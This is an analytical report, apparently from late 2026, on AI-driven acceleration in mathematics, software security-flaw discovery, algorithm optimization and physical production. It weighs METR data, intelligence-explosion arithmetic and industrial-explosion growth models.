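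The pace then increased sharply. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. The result, as described in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), is that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. This took a large swarm of agents 88 hours and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or significant progress on, 372 groups of problems. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average solution needed about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

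One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, it is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how irregularly prime numbers occur. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that kept narrowing higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which excludes them from a strip of fixed width.

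On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work with Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, but said in the announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, specialists from the Lean community and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Several independently written checking programs accepted the proof, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

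OpenAI followed on 4 December with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two shapes as equivalent if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter kind, smooth equivalence, also forbids corners and creases. In 1956 John Milnor found "exotic" seven-dimensional spheres, which are equivalent to the ordinary sphere in the first sense but not the second, but nobody knew whether four-dimensional examples existed. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) explains that the model distinguished them from the ordinary sphere with a calculation Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s, which gives the same answer for smoothly equivalent spaces. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* adds that the Lean proof uses a different argument and covers only the central claim that exotic four-dimensional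 spheres exist.

### Counting solved problems

Announcements of this kind don't show how fast mathematics is progressing. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR tried to measure this by counting solutions to problems that mathematicians had listed in advance.

| List | Problems | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert (1900) | 28, counting parts separately | 12 | 0 |
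| Stephen Smale (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Open Problems Project (geometry for computers) | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green (2018) | 101 | about 16 | 2, one of them only in part |

METR concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated but called these lists of open problems weak evidence. Most contain too few problems to show a trend. Just under two problems a year on Green's list were solved from 2019 to 2025, and about three were solved in the first part of 2026, but the increase could be due to chance.

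There are enough Erdős problems to measure a trend, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom's website cites, although Bloom had warned against doing this. The resulting series speeds up in 2024, which METR could not explain, and again in 2026. New papers are easier to count but even harder to interpret, because a paper does not necessarily contain a discovery. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July.

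The counts for the most famous lists were out of date within three months. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are on both Smale's list and the Millennium list. In late November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which solves another problem on Smale's list (Sophie Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps stays manageable however many digits the numbers have.

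With these three additions, mathematicians and AI have solved eight of Smale's 18 problems. People solved four in the 28 years after Smale wrote the list, and AI helped to solve the other four between July and November 2026. The faster pace is unlikely to be chance, but AI companies had chosen famous problems as targets, so these solutions probably exaggerate the speed-up across mathematics.

Success rates roughly indicate progress on less famous problems. In May, a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI's 372 groups of results in October came from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. The comparison is loose because the problems differed and some of OpenAI's solutions were partial. Still, each of OpenAI's solutions was cheap, so a sudden increase in spending cannot easily explain the October results.

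Some of the burst came from working through a backlog. In August, OpenAI's Astra model constructed a non-sofic group, a type of algebraic object whose existence had been uncertain. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) reports that two older models then constructed one through their ordinary chat interfaces. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* describes a similar test, in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the unit distance result in eight attempts. If models could solve such problems before anyone asked them to, a wave of solutions could follow even if proving one theorem didn't help prove the next.

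### Do theorems help to prove more theorems?

Mathematical results lead to further results, sometimes very quickly. Soon after the unit distance result, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which predicted that for any set of numbers, either the sums or the products of pairs must take many different values. Alpöge's own timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a technique from OpenAI's release on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with a more general version of the hypothesis. In that time, a rival used one company's result to help solve a much harder problem. By comparison, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about 30 months to develop.

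Some tools have also helped with several problems at once. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the question of whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), many of that month's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted by writing that a proof that P and NP differ felt close for the first time.

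Theorems have always helped mathematicians prove more theorems, but this did not make mathematics accelerate without bound, because a proof adds to what researchers know and not to the number of researchers. In 2026, AI began to add to the research labour as well. OpenAI described the model that solved Navier–Stokes as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its predecessor from weeks earlier. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, Gowers says that AI went that year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher.

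For AI and mathematics to keep accelerating each other, mathematics would have to improve AI. Proofs verified by Lean can serve as training data, as they did in OpenAI's early system, and practice on hard problems may improve reasoning in general. How much the companies gain from this is not public. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the same skill may speed up AI research, or may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A good test would be to freeze one model, let it build on its own theorems for a year, and see whether its rate of discovery rises.

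### The exponent 9/4

If any theorem could speed up AI directly, it would probably be one about multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, because AI systems spend most of their computing time on this. The ordinary method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to larger tables, by repeatedly dividing them into four blocks, lowers the total to about n^2.81.

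By 2024, researchers had lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.3713. Six improvements since 2010 had reduced it by only 0.0024 in total, and METR cited the exponent as a case where progress showed no sign of accelerating. OpenAI's model then lowered the bound to 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 2.25 on 2 October, a total reduction about fifty times that of the six earlier improvements combined. Several mathematicians soon proved the new bound by their own methods.

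On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether a list contains the same word twice. Companion papers prove that such networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method is impossible. The Lean proof covers only algorithms without division, but this makes little difference to the exponent.

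Within two months, AI reached the limit for this quantity and proved that it was the limit, so further research cannot improve it.

The theorem does not make AI cheaper to run. If the fixed factors were equal, lowering the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25 would make multiplying tables with 10,000 rows about three times as fast. But the exponent only describes how the number of steps grows for extremely large tables. It leaves out the fixed factors, which can cancel the gain at ordinary sizes. Maier expects no effect on practical computing. The theorem does not rule out faster methods at the sizes computers actually use, so programmers can still look for them.

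Mathematics as a whole has a different kind of limit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a computer can list the axioms of a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic, there are statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. There is also no computable limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, given the length of its statement. If there were, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying all proofs up to that length. So no AI, however capable, can be guaranteed to settle every problem. This matters little for the speed of discovery, since people have made progress for almost a century despite Gödel's theorem, and a proof that a question is undecidable is itself a result.

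### Questions and readers

AI is using up the short lists of famous problems. Bloom's website still had 652 open Erdős problems when Quanta counted, but many are minor, and at October's pace AI would soon exhaust the list if it could solve all of them. New results raise new questions. In late October, for example, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, which reopened the question of how fast those problems can be solved. But someone has to recognise which questions are worth asking, and AI had shown much less ability to do this than to answer them.

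Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician whose forecast METR quotes as an extreme view, predicted in August that AI would solve about 99% of current questions by the end of 2026. That now looks far too high. OpenAI's model solved or advanced only about a tenth of the problems in its October test, although the company did not try especially hard on each. Tao erred in the other direction when he suggested in October, 35 days before the announcement, that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

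Mathematicians also disagree about whether a solution is worth much if nobody understands it. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) that a problem's importance depends on the new research it opens up and what its proof reveals about other problems. After the Navier–Stokes result, Hairer and 27 other Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues also signed it.

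James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that AI had produced it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined familiar ideas in a new way. His first impression of the full proof was that it used something completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point in competing with AI. Wouter van Doorn, an amateur who works in customer service, still enjoys turning AI's arguments into shorter and more general proofs.

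Reviewers are overloaded. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 groups of October results came with Lean proofs at first, and the company withdrew three of the unchecked papers after someone found a sign error. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is still a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI also says its model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof, which outsiders cannot read.

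On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before publication, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that monthly submissions across all fields had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October. At two a month, a single submitter would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The company posted them on the software-sharing site GitHub instead.

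These delays slow human readers much more than they slow the next proof. Claude built on OpenAI's October results within weeks, long before mathematicians had digested them. Any program can use a theorem that Lean has accepted, even if no person has read its proof. Human understanding would limit progress if people had to grasp each result before choosing the next question, and for now people still choose most of the questions.

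## Finding security flaws, and why AI speeds up some fields more than others

The count of security flaws found in software accelerated more sharply in 2026 than any other public record of discovery. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that could let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. Published flaws get a number in an international catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so anyone can count them. Some other fields that also seem well suited to AI have hardly sped up.

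### Counting flaws

In its August comparison of discovery across fields, METR plotted every public data series it could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI. This method includes work people did with AI's help as well as work AI did alone, but it cannot show what caused a change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

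The table shows METR's counts for four software makers. cURL, which transfers files, and OpenSSL, which encrypts connections, are free programs that much other software relies on. The fourth column is the 2026 count scaled up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
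| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1% |

The last column probably understates AI's role, because a company does not have to explain how it found a flaw in its own product. In July, Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google found 401 of the 433 itself and credits better AI models and the accompanying investment.

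The counts rose much further after METR's note. By 10 November, Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, the company had averaged about 100 a month. One November release of Firefox fixed almost 100 flaws, nearly half as many as were fixed in the browser in all of 2025.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, forecast in June that about 66,000 flaws would be published across all software in 2026 (Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026)). The total passed that number in September. The monthly figures below come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), and "serious" means rated high or critical.

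| Month in 2026 | Flaws published | Change from previous month | Serious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 6,824 | +21% | 3,247 |
| June | 7,815 | +15% | 4,125 |
| July | 9,756 | +25% | 5,421 |
| August | 12,252 | +26% | 7,045 |
| September | 14,922 | +22% | 7,748 |
| October | 17,001 | +14% | 8,492 |
| November | 17,223 | +1% | 7,995 |

The monthly average in 2025 was about 4,000. For the acceleration to continue, the growth rate would have to keep rising, but it fell in each of the three months after August. November is a day shorter than October, so comparing their totals slightly understates growth, and the drop in serious flaws may disappear once someone rates the 1,493 still-unrated November flaws.

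Some of the rise comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. Two large cataloguers, GitHub and VulnCheck, added old records in 2026, and organisations differ in what they count as a flaw. But the rise also appears in Epoch AI's (2026) narrower count of serious flaws at 21 established organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. Their July total was about 2,500, five times the highest monthly total before April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws by itself.

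### Flaws that attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. METR found that lists of exploited flaws had grown much less than lists of known ones. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. VulnCheck warned that attacks often come months or years after a flaw is published.

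That warning was justified. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted the entries in the US government's list of exploited flaws. The government added 172 from January to July 2026, up from 152 in the same months of 2025. From August to 27 November, just after METR's data ended, it added 152, more than double the 72 added in the same period a year earlier.

VulnCheck's wider list supports the same conclusion. The share of published flaws it lists as exploited fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the share was still about 1.4% in November, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply. Exploited flaws must therefore have grown about as fast as published ones since the summer. One possible reason is that attackers use AI to study the fixes. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's security researchers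 think this may be easier for attackers than finding new flaws.

### Can the counts keep rising?

Old code contains a finite number of flaws, so better searching produces a burst of discoveries, after which people can find flaws only as fast as programmers create them. Suppose a body of software has 100,000 hidden flaws, programmers add 1,000 a month, and people find 1% of the hidden flaws each month. That is also 1,000, so the total stays constant. If AI raises the share to 10%, people find 10,000 flaws in the first month. But fewer hidden flaws then remain, so the rate falls to about 3,500 a month after a year and eventually returns to 1,000.

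AI also helps people write more code, so the number of new flaws could keep growing. Many may never be counted, because people use AI to make small applications that no catalogue covers. The number of published flaws could grow without bound only if the amount of catalogued software did too.

Nobody knows how large the stock is. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes how the security expert Dan Geer proposed estimating it with a method biologists use to count frogs. Two teams search the same code independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

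N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are the same, the code has about 200 flaws, of which 60 are still hidden. If only four are the same, it has about 2,000. The estimate will be too low when both teams use similar AI models, because the teams will tend to find the same flaws.

The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that AI can search nearly all of a program for security flaws, whereas skilled people were so scarce that they examined only a small part of most programs. In the long run this should favour defenders, because a flaw is gone once someone has found and fixed it. But the essay expects trouble in 2026 and 2027 because fixes take a long time to reach users.

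Fixing flaws is currently the bottleneck. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and publish it. Organisations that use the software then have to install the fix, and many test each update first. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to fix an exploited flaw, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026). In January, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team (Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026)). In a British survey, 22% of security chiefs admitted calling in sick or booking a holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly update day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*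 (2026).

The flattening in November is hard to interpret because companies usually publish a flaw when they have fixed it, so the counts partly measure how fast people fix flaws. By May, Anthropic's model had already identified more than 10,000 serious flaws, but by 9 November VulnCheck could credit the company with only 442 published ones. Other organisations may have published some of the rest under their own names. The flattening could mean that flaws are getting harder to find, or that people have a large backlog to deal with.

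Finding security flaws only weakly speeds up finding more of them. One flaw may point to similar ones, and confirmed flaws can serve as training data for AI. But fixing a thousand flaws does not make the next thousand easier to find in the way that better AI makes AI research easier. Most of the speedup comes from outside the field, from better models and larger budgets.

### Seven records that barely moved

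METR also examined seven public records of algorithm optimization, the search for faster or more efficient methods, and saw no clear acceleration in any of them. Three of them came up earlier: the chess program Stockfish, the planning program Gurobi and the matrix multiplication exponent. The others are:

- **nanoGPT**, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but AI gets credit for only five of the improvements, and they account for a fairly small share of the total.
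- **CIFAR-10**, a contest to train an image classifier on a single chip. An AI system made by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large for this contest.
- **The Hutter Prize**, for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Nobody has improved the record since October 2023.
- **MIPLIB**, a library of difficult planning problems. The biggest waves of better solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020.

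AI has since lowered the exponent to its limit of 9/4, so a record that has been flat for years can still change suddenly. But this was a mathematical proof, and it provides little evidence about whether AI can make a chess program or a training run faster.

METR found the lack of movement puzzling. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had improved the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, with a simple model and hardly any computing power. If records were that easy to break, other people should have been breaking them everywhere.

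### Four explanations and the cost of checking

METR suggests the difference could come from spending, how hard the tasks are for AI, secrecy or data quality.

Companies have spent heavily on finding flaws. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for this purpose, and fear of attackers gives every software maker a reason to search. But the AI researcher Jerry Tworek noted that people had already used a lot of AI on nanoGPT with little result, and joked that we have "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". To test whether spending explains the difference, someone could give the same model the same budget in each field and record how the number of discoveries rises with spending. They could also run an older model with a larger budget. If it found nearly as many flaws as a new one, spending would explain most of the surge.

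Differences in difficulty probably explain much of why AI speeds up some fields more than others. A security flaw is usually a local mistake that someone can find without understanding the rest of the system. *Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D* recounts that Anthropic said Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws but did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. A reader commenting on that essay argues that this compares a narrow task with a whole job. AI could probably also take over a job that consisted only of finding slow code, while research engineers still have to weigh trade-offs and make larger design decisions.

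The two kinds of record also count different things, which METR's list leaves out. Every new flaw adds one to the total, but an attempt at optimization counts only if it beats the best result so far. Suppose AI makes ten times as many attempts possible. It then finds about ten times as many flaws, as long as plenty remain. For optimization, suppose the quality of each attempt is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that very good attempts are rare. The best of 1,000 attempts scores about 7.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 9.8. The same tenfold increase in attempts therefore raises the number of flaws found by about 900% and the best optimization score by about 31%, so some of the contrast would exist even if AI were equally good at both tasks.

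Secrecy matters most for AI itself. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, but a company that fixes a flaw in its software has to tell customers to install the update. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one calculation 23% faster, which shortened the training of a Gemini model by 1%. OpenAI reported a 15% gain in how efficiently a model generates text. Neither improvement would show up in the seven records. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with developing advanced AI, so outsiders may find less than the company's own staff. The doubled pace that METR later measured inside Anthropic fits this explanation. Nobody has a comparable reason to hide improvements to Stockfish, which is open to everyone. If AI companies published dated records of their efficiency gains, even a year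 late, others could compare them with Stockfish's improvements.

Poor data could hide an acceleration in some series. Gurobi publishes one figure a year, and the Hutter Prize has too few entries to show a trend. But Stockfish's steady improvement is real, because an independent tester has every new version play 20,000 games against the same opponent.

How easy it is to check results matters to all four explanations. A computer can often test a suspected flaw by attacking a copy of the program, and Lean can check a proof. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is easy. Within AI research, that means AI should help more with improving how a finished model runs than with designing new kinds of network, which someone has to train before anyone knows whether they work. But checking is also fairly easy in several of the contests where AI has made little difference, so easy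 checks seem to be necessary for very fast progress but not sufficient. Researchers could test how much they matter by making the check slower or less reliable while keeping the task and the model the same.

### Narrow and broad capability

If AI research did accelerate by itself, the gains might stay in fields like these. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capability lagged behind.

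In their model, broad capability accelerates only if

(total strength of the algorithm loop) + (change in how much better algorithms help broad capability) > 1

The loop's strength is the total elasticity from the first section, and algorithms accelerate when it is above 1. The added term is the percentage change in the benefit to broad capability when algorithms become 1% better. Suppose the loop's strength is 1.2, but the benefit shrinks by 0.4% for every 1% improvement in algorithms. The sum is 0.8, which is below 1, so growth in broad capability slows. By the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, they are improving about 58% faster than at the start, while broad capability is growing about 37% more slowly.

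The benefit could shrink if broad skills need data that better algorithms cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the division is too simple. Acceleration might well include everything that is easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics, and some of these skills could eventually carry over to other work. The records of 2026 roughly fit this pattern, with mathematics and security far ahead, but they don't show whether the gap will last.

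### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably speed up technology as a whole. The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, tenfold from better training and 2.5-fold from more computing power to run the models. Once AI could do as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

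They then calculate how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade, using the Jones equation from the first section. They set the overlap penalty λ at 0.75 and diminishing returns β at 2.4 for the whole economy. With 4% more researchers every year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year, instead of 4%, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years this comes to

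21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

so research effort has to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, in which AI does not speed up its own development and companies stop increasing the computing power they use for training, research effort grows fivefold a year. That would be a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories and experiments. If these made up 30% of research inputs and did not grow, the same arithmetic would require about a 7,000-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. They expect AI to choose experiments much more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also expect faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development. They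 think a century's worth of progress could still happen if the fast fields advanced far enough to make up for the slow ones.

The margin depends heavily on the equation. In a footnote based on a point by Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try one in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because the work that many researchers can do side by side runs out. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then gives growth of 19.6% a year, only a little more than the 15% that is ten times the normal rate in that calculation. This still doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in this case their conclusion is no longer clear.

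They also assume that AI will be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. Their evidence came mostly from programming and science tests. AI has improved enormously at both since 2025, but we can't infer from that how well it would do where nobody can write a good test.

### Learning without practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that AI could learn most fields from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that an AI system that used tests to improve itself would get better at the tests but might be no better at running a company or designing weapons that work in a real war.

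AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of programs, so a model that learns to predict this text is learning to program. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but hardly any record of someone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, says an engineer spends a week on each task to correct a single failure. If skills carried over easily from one field to another, AI companies would not need to pay for these tasks.

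Better algorithms could let AI learn from fewer examples, but Reed replies that this cannot help when there are none. Patel and Han found that newer data improved training more than newer recipes did, which supports the emphasis on data, although they tested only tiny models.

Simulation is the most serious alternative. Reed objects that AI cannot build a good simulation of a task it does not yet understand, or tell whether it is improving at that task. Automatic grading is already unreliable in programming. On one well-known test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that the graders accept. Business and politics are harder still to simulate because success depends on what millions of people want, and some of that information doesn't exist until they make their choices. Reed spends weeks planning for games of Twilight Imperium, a complicated board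 game that lasts about twelve hours, but the plans are useless within five minutes.

This objection is much stronger for some fields than for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss simulations of materials, robots and chemical reactions, where the laws of physics do not depend on anyone's preferences and occasional experiments can reveal errors. Reed's best examples are negotiations, elections and markets. Someone could accept both arguments and expect AI to make rapid progress on new materials but remain mediocre at management.

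Reed does not rule out superintelligence, but thinks AI would have to learn most skills by working in the real economy. That need not take very long, because AI companies could take over one industry at a time and run the businesses themselves to collect the data they need. But the pace would depend on customers, managers and regulators as well as the speed of AI research.

The surge in discovered security flaws can't settle this disagreement, since both sides expect AI to do well with code. A more informative test would take a skill with few records and no automatic check, such as negotiating a contract, and keep AI out of that work for a year while AI research continued. If the new models then negotiated with real people much better than the old ones did, that would be strong evidence against Reed's argument.

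## Robots, factories and physical production

Factories already build machines for other factories, but each new factory also needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. If robots and AI could do all the work, companies could manufacture the workforce too, and production could grow as fast as the whole system could copy itself. Researchers call this rapid, accelerating growth in physical production an industrial explosion.

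Growth of this kind could be very fast without accelerating. Suppose a group of robots and factories can build an equally good copy of itself in a year. The stock then doubles every year, which is exponential growth with a growth exponent of 1. That is far faster than today's economy, which takes decades to double, but the growth rate would stay constant. Growth keeps accelerating only if each doubling takes less time than the last, so the machines have to become easier to build as they multiply.

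The Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots day and night, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But assembly is only the last step. For robot production to be fully automated, machines would also have to mine the ore, make the steel, motors and chips, and build the next factory. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar report in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

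### From AI-directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. The first would rely on human workers, because AI will probably master office work before it can control robots well. AI systems could direct these workers, following each task through phone cameras and microphones and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double what each worker produces, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about tenfold.

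That gain would happen only once, and the estimate may be too high. The tripling assumes that AI could make the average firm as productive as the top firms. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and part of that gap comes from things like location, which better management cannot change. Twice as many manual workers would also need more machines and materials before they could produce twice as much.

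In the next stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast such a system could copy itself. One uses data on US manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If their entire output had been more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Running the factories at night and letting AI manage them could shorten this to a year or less.

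The other estimate, which they trust less, starts from a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, it pays for itself in five months. But a growing robot population also needs new factories, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might lower it to about one. The main text gives a doubling time of roughly a year, while the appendix gives a more cautious "few years".

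The last stage relies on nanotechnology, or machines built on the scale of molecules. Small organisms can reproduce quickly. Populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think the shortest doubling time for machines is probably days or weeks. But the comparison with animals is weak, because a fruit fly grows on food that other organisms have made and doesn't need to smelt metal or print circuits.

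### How fast an economy can copy itself

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. In his model, a certain mix of industries lets them all grow at the same rate, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

A made-up economy with two kinds of plant shows why. Each steelworks makes 4 loads of steel a year. Each machine works can build 2 new plants of either kind a year, and each new plant takes 2 loads of steel. Robots do all the work and nothing wears out. With 50 plants of each kind, the steelworks make 200 loads, exactly enough for the machine works to build 100 plants. If they build 50 of each kind, the economy doubles in size, and it can double again the following year.

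Now suppose the economy starts with 90 steelworks and 10 machine works. The machine works can build only 20 plants in the first year, however much steel there is. The owners make every new plant a machine works until there are as many machine works as steelworks.

| Start of year | Steelworks | Machine works | All plants | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 20% |
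| 2 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 50% |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 100% |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 360 | 100% |

Growth rises from 20% to 50% to 100% in successive years because the economy is moving towards its fastest mix, and it then stays at 100%. Someone who saw only the rise might expect a singularity, but faster growth would require better technology. If a new plant took half as much steel and half as long to build, the balanced economy would grow by 200% a year.

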